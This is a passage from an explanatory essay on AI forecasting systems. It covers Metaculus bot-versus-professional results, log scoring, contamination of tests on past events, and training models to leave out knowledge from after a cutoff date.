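Other systems do more research. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several searches in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how an agent from the forecasting company Preseen read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, argues that AI systems work fast enough to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies, where a person would have to rely on judgment.

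Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a bill this month. If 3 of 20 comparable bills passed within a month, the base rate is 15%, or odds of 3 to 17. The system then looks at the people involved. It finds that the party leader has scheduled a vote, and estimates that this is five times as likely if the bill will pass as if it won't. The odds become 15 to 17, or about 47%. Five attempts at this reasoning might give 35%, 42%, 47%, 50% and 80%. The median is 47%, and the 80% forecast has little effect on it.

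How much averaging helps depends on whether the forecasts share their errors. If each of *n* forecasts has an error variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *n*)

Averaging five forecasts reduces the variance by only 8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 56% if the correlation is 0.3. Five attempts by one model with the same news probably share most of their errors, which is a good reason to combine different models and searches.

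It isn't clear how much of the bots' success comes from reading the news. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, came fourth among Metaculus's own bots in early 2026, so a model doesn't need recent training data to do well. The news summary may have made up for o3's older training data. However, when Metaculus ran one older model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools and with no search at all, the bot without search wasn't clearly worse than the one using Metaculus's usual news service. More reasoning had a more consistent effect. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, the one that reasoned more scored higher.

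### Scoring one question

Metaculus compares two teams with a head-to-head score:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* includes a question on whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The professionals put the chance at 78%, partly because Musk had been going to many of the same events as Donald Trump. The bots put it at 20%, and one wrote that no public report mentioned such a plan. Musk didn't attend. The bots had given that outcome 80% and the professionals 22%, so the bots scored 100 × ln(0.80 / 0.22) ≈ 129. If Musk had attended, they would have scored 100 × ln(0.20 / 0.78) ≈ −136.

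The logarithm rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* and reports *x*, the part of the expected score that depends on the report is proportional to

*p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*)

The slope of this expression is *p*/*x* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), which is zero only when *x* = *p*. Reporting an *x* above or below *p* lowers the expected score.

The logarithm also lets a single question have a large effect on the average score. Metaculus once asked whether any of its bots would reach the top 100 in a tournament where two of them ranked 277th and 299th. The professionals gave this a 0.7% chance and the bots gave it 81%. A bot did reach the top 100, which earned the bots about 475 points against the professionals. According to Metaculus, the bots had failed to find their current ranks and were just optimistic about AI. In a comparison of 99 questions, one such result raises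 the bots' average by 4.8 points.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

Each season, Metaculus puts some of the bots' questions to a team of ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team of the ten best bots, judged by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't join it through luck on the shared ones.

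Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won again, by 0.26 points per question. These are the bot team's scores in all six comparisons:

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
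| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate from the published p-value of 0.935. The summer result is a statistical tie, but the interval is wide enough that either the professionals or the bots could be several points better. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be luck. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it about 0.3% less.

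The bots and the professionals tied as teams, but when Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts probably helps the bots more, because the professionals have already read one another's arguments and so share more of their errors. Adding weaker bots doesn't help, though. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

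Metaculus also broke down the spring results by type of question. The bots were 2.5 points behind on 63 yes-or-no questions and 5.0 behind on nine multiple-choice questions, but 3.5 ahead on numeric questions. A year earlier, they had been between 15 and 33 points behind on all three types. These samples are small, and the lead on numeric questions may be partly due to the software. Bots can submit a forecast with a spike at every whole number, while people have to shape theirs by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

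The professionals also did better on 64% of the spring questions, usually by a small margin. The bots stayed close overall because many of their wins were by larger margins.

Other competitions have produced similar results. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, Preseen's system came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who reported these standings, compared such results to exhibition matches rather than strict tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported a similar result for AI models on a separate benchmark, where superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, set the human standard.

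Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but two of its points deserve weight. First, an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. In one case involving the US Federal Reserve, the superforecasters hardly changed theirs and were right. Second, Metaculus's questions are all short-term, and being good at predicting the next three months may not carry over to the next five years. Good Judgment also cites the professionals' "large margin" over the bots on Metaculus, but that describes the seasons up to mid-2025.

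Top forecasters already use AI for research, according to de Neufville, so some of the professionals' remaining lead over AI systems may come from combining their own judgment with AI.

### Why past events make poor tests

A live tournament takes months to produce a result. It would be much quicker to ask a model about events that are already over, but the model may remember how they ended. Even a little memory distorts the score a lot. Suppose a model gives the actual outcome a probability of 65% when it is really forecasting and 97% when it remembers. If it remembers 30% of the outcomes, its average score rises by

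0.3 × 100 × ln(0.97 / 0.65) ≈ 12 points

That is more than half of the professionals' lead in spring 2025.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't make it forecast as if it didn't know. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting competitions. For events before a model's cutoff, the prompt told it to reason as if it knew nothing after an earlier date. These forecasts weren't equivalent to those for events after the cutoff, when the model really didn't know the outcomes. Asking for structured reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The two sets contained different questions, which might account for some of the difference. But FinDendro, which tried a similar instruction on GPT-5 with the same facts, found the same problem.

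More recent training data can give a model an unfair advantage in forecasting, even if the data doesn't reveal the outcomes. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, checked a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches and found no sign that the model already had the answers to its test questions. However, the model's training data ended closer to the test dates than some rivals' did, which may have helped it choose better searches.

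*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids the problem by using simulated events. It runs a new simulation up to a certain point, gives the model a report on the state of the simulated world, and has the model predict what happens next. Researchers can score the answers immediately, and no model can have seen them before. However, such a test doesn't show whether a system can find and interpret real news.

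### Training a model to leave out later knowledge

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to make tests on past events usable by changing the model. A model asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015, for example, should leave out Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company. Ding and colleagues call the use of later knowledge "leakage". They found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that both instructions worked better before the question than after it.

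Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers has a basic limitation here, because the same answer can be acceptable for one cutoff date but not for another. Ding and colleagues therefore trained models to criticise answers. Each training example contains a question, a cutoff date and a proposed answer. A stronger model writes a critique that identifies any claim based on knowledge from after the cutoff, explains why it breaks the rule, and gives a verdict. The model being trained learns to produce these critiques. In the tests, it answers questions without writing a critique first.

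| Model | Leakage, questions about one event | Leakage, encyclopedia-style text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 76.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on answers | 35.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% |

The share of accurate claims in the encyclopedia-style text also rose, from 61.7% to 66.2%. When the researchers used critiques that checked only whether claims were true, leakage in these texts went back up to 22.0%. The drop in leakage therefore depended on checking dates.

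The 0.8% is harder to interpret. On questions about a single event, the scoring counts any answer that matches the real outcome as leakage, even if it was an honest forecast. GPT-5.4's leakage rate was 49.6% when the cutoff was one day before the event and 7.2% when it was 30 days before. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble with dates close to an event, but events are also easier to predict the day before.

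The trained Qwen model gave the real outcome in only 1.6% of the one-day cases. If even a modest share of those events was predictable, a good forecaster would have scored higher. The model may have learned to avoid the answer it remembers, which still uses that memory, and a test on past events would then understate its forecasting ability. Ding and colleagues could check this by comparing the original and trained models on events after the end of their training data. If the trained model forecasts those events as well as the original, it has learned to ignore what it remembers without losing its ability to predict.

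### Predicting actors and dealing with them

The bots' success at prediction also has limits, because base rates are useful only while the future resembles the past. The actor who switches after round 20 is hard to predict for the same reason. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In mid-2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, that year. Alexander counts this forecast among their failures.

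The larger limit of these tournaments is that forecasters observe events without taking part in them. Nine of the ten best-placed independent bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. The same model did poorly at inferring its opponent's beliefs in hide-and-seek and at the household team tasks. GPT-4.1, which kept helping the Jester to win when it played as a werewolf, came seventh among Metaculus's own 65 bots when it had an optimised prompt. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain the gap between these results.

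Forecasting in the tournament is easier than interacting with another actor in several ways. Musk didn't base his decision about attending the Super Bowl on the bots' forecast, whereas a hide-and-seek opponent reacts to every choice. The forecaster also receives a clear question and has time to search, while Agent A in the picture-frame task had to realise for itself that a partner might guess. Finally, a forecaster can average many attempts. A negotiator with enough time could also run several forecasts before replying, but it can send only one reply, and the other side will remember it.

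Prediction markets are somewhere in between, because other traders respond to a bot's bets by changing their prices. One founder told Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believes the claim. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so a few such stories are weak evidence of how well these systems trade in general.

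An agent that has to act also needs a different kind of forecast. To choose between actions, it has to estimate

value of action *a* = Σ (probability of outcome *y* if the agent does *a*) × (value of *y*), summed over the possible outcomes

Most tournament questions are only about how likely an event is. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind superforecasters.

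Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a negotiator. Suppose buyers have made 100 low offers, 90 to desperate sellers and 10 to others. Desperate sellers accept 80% of low offers and the others accept 10%, so 73% of the offers were accepted. But if only half of all sellers are desperate, an agent that makes a low offer to a randomly chosen seller will succeed 45% of the time. The recorded rate is higher because the earlier buyers mostly approached desperate sellers, whereas the agent needs to know what effect its own offer would have.

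Researchers can use a simulation to see what would have happened after a different offer, which they can't observe in the real world. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. The same set-up could measure how much worse a model does when it has to act as well as forecast. The model would first forecast a rival's moves as an observer, then take over a player from the same saved position and forecast that rival again. If its forecasts stayed accurate but it still lost, its weakness would be in choosing what to do. If its forecasts got worse as soon as the rival began to respond to it, a good tournament record would be a poor guide to how well the model can negotiate.
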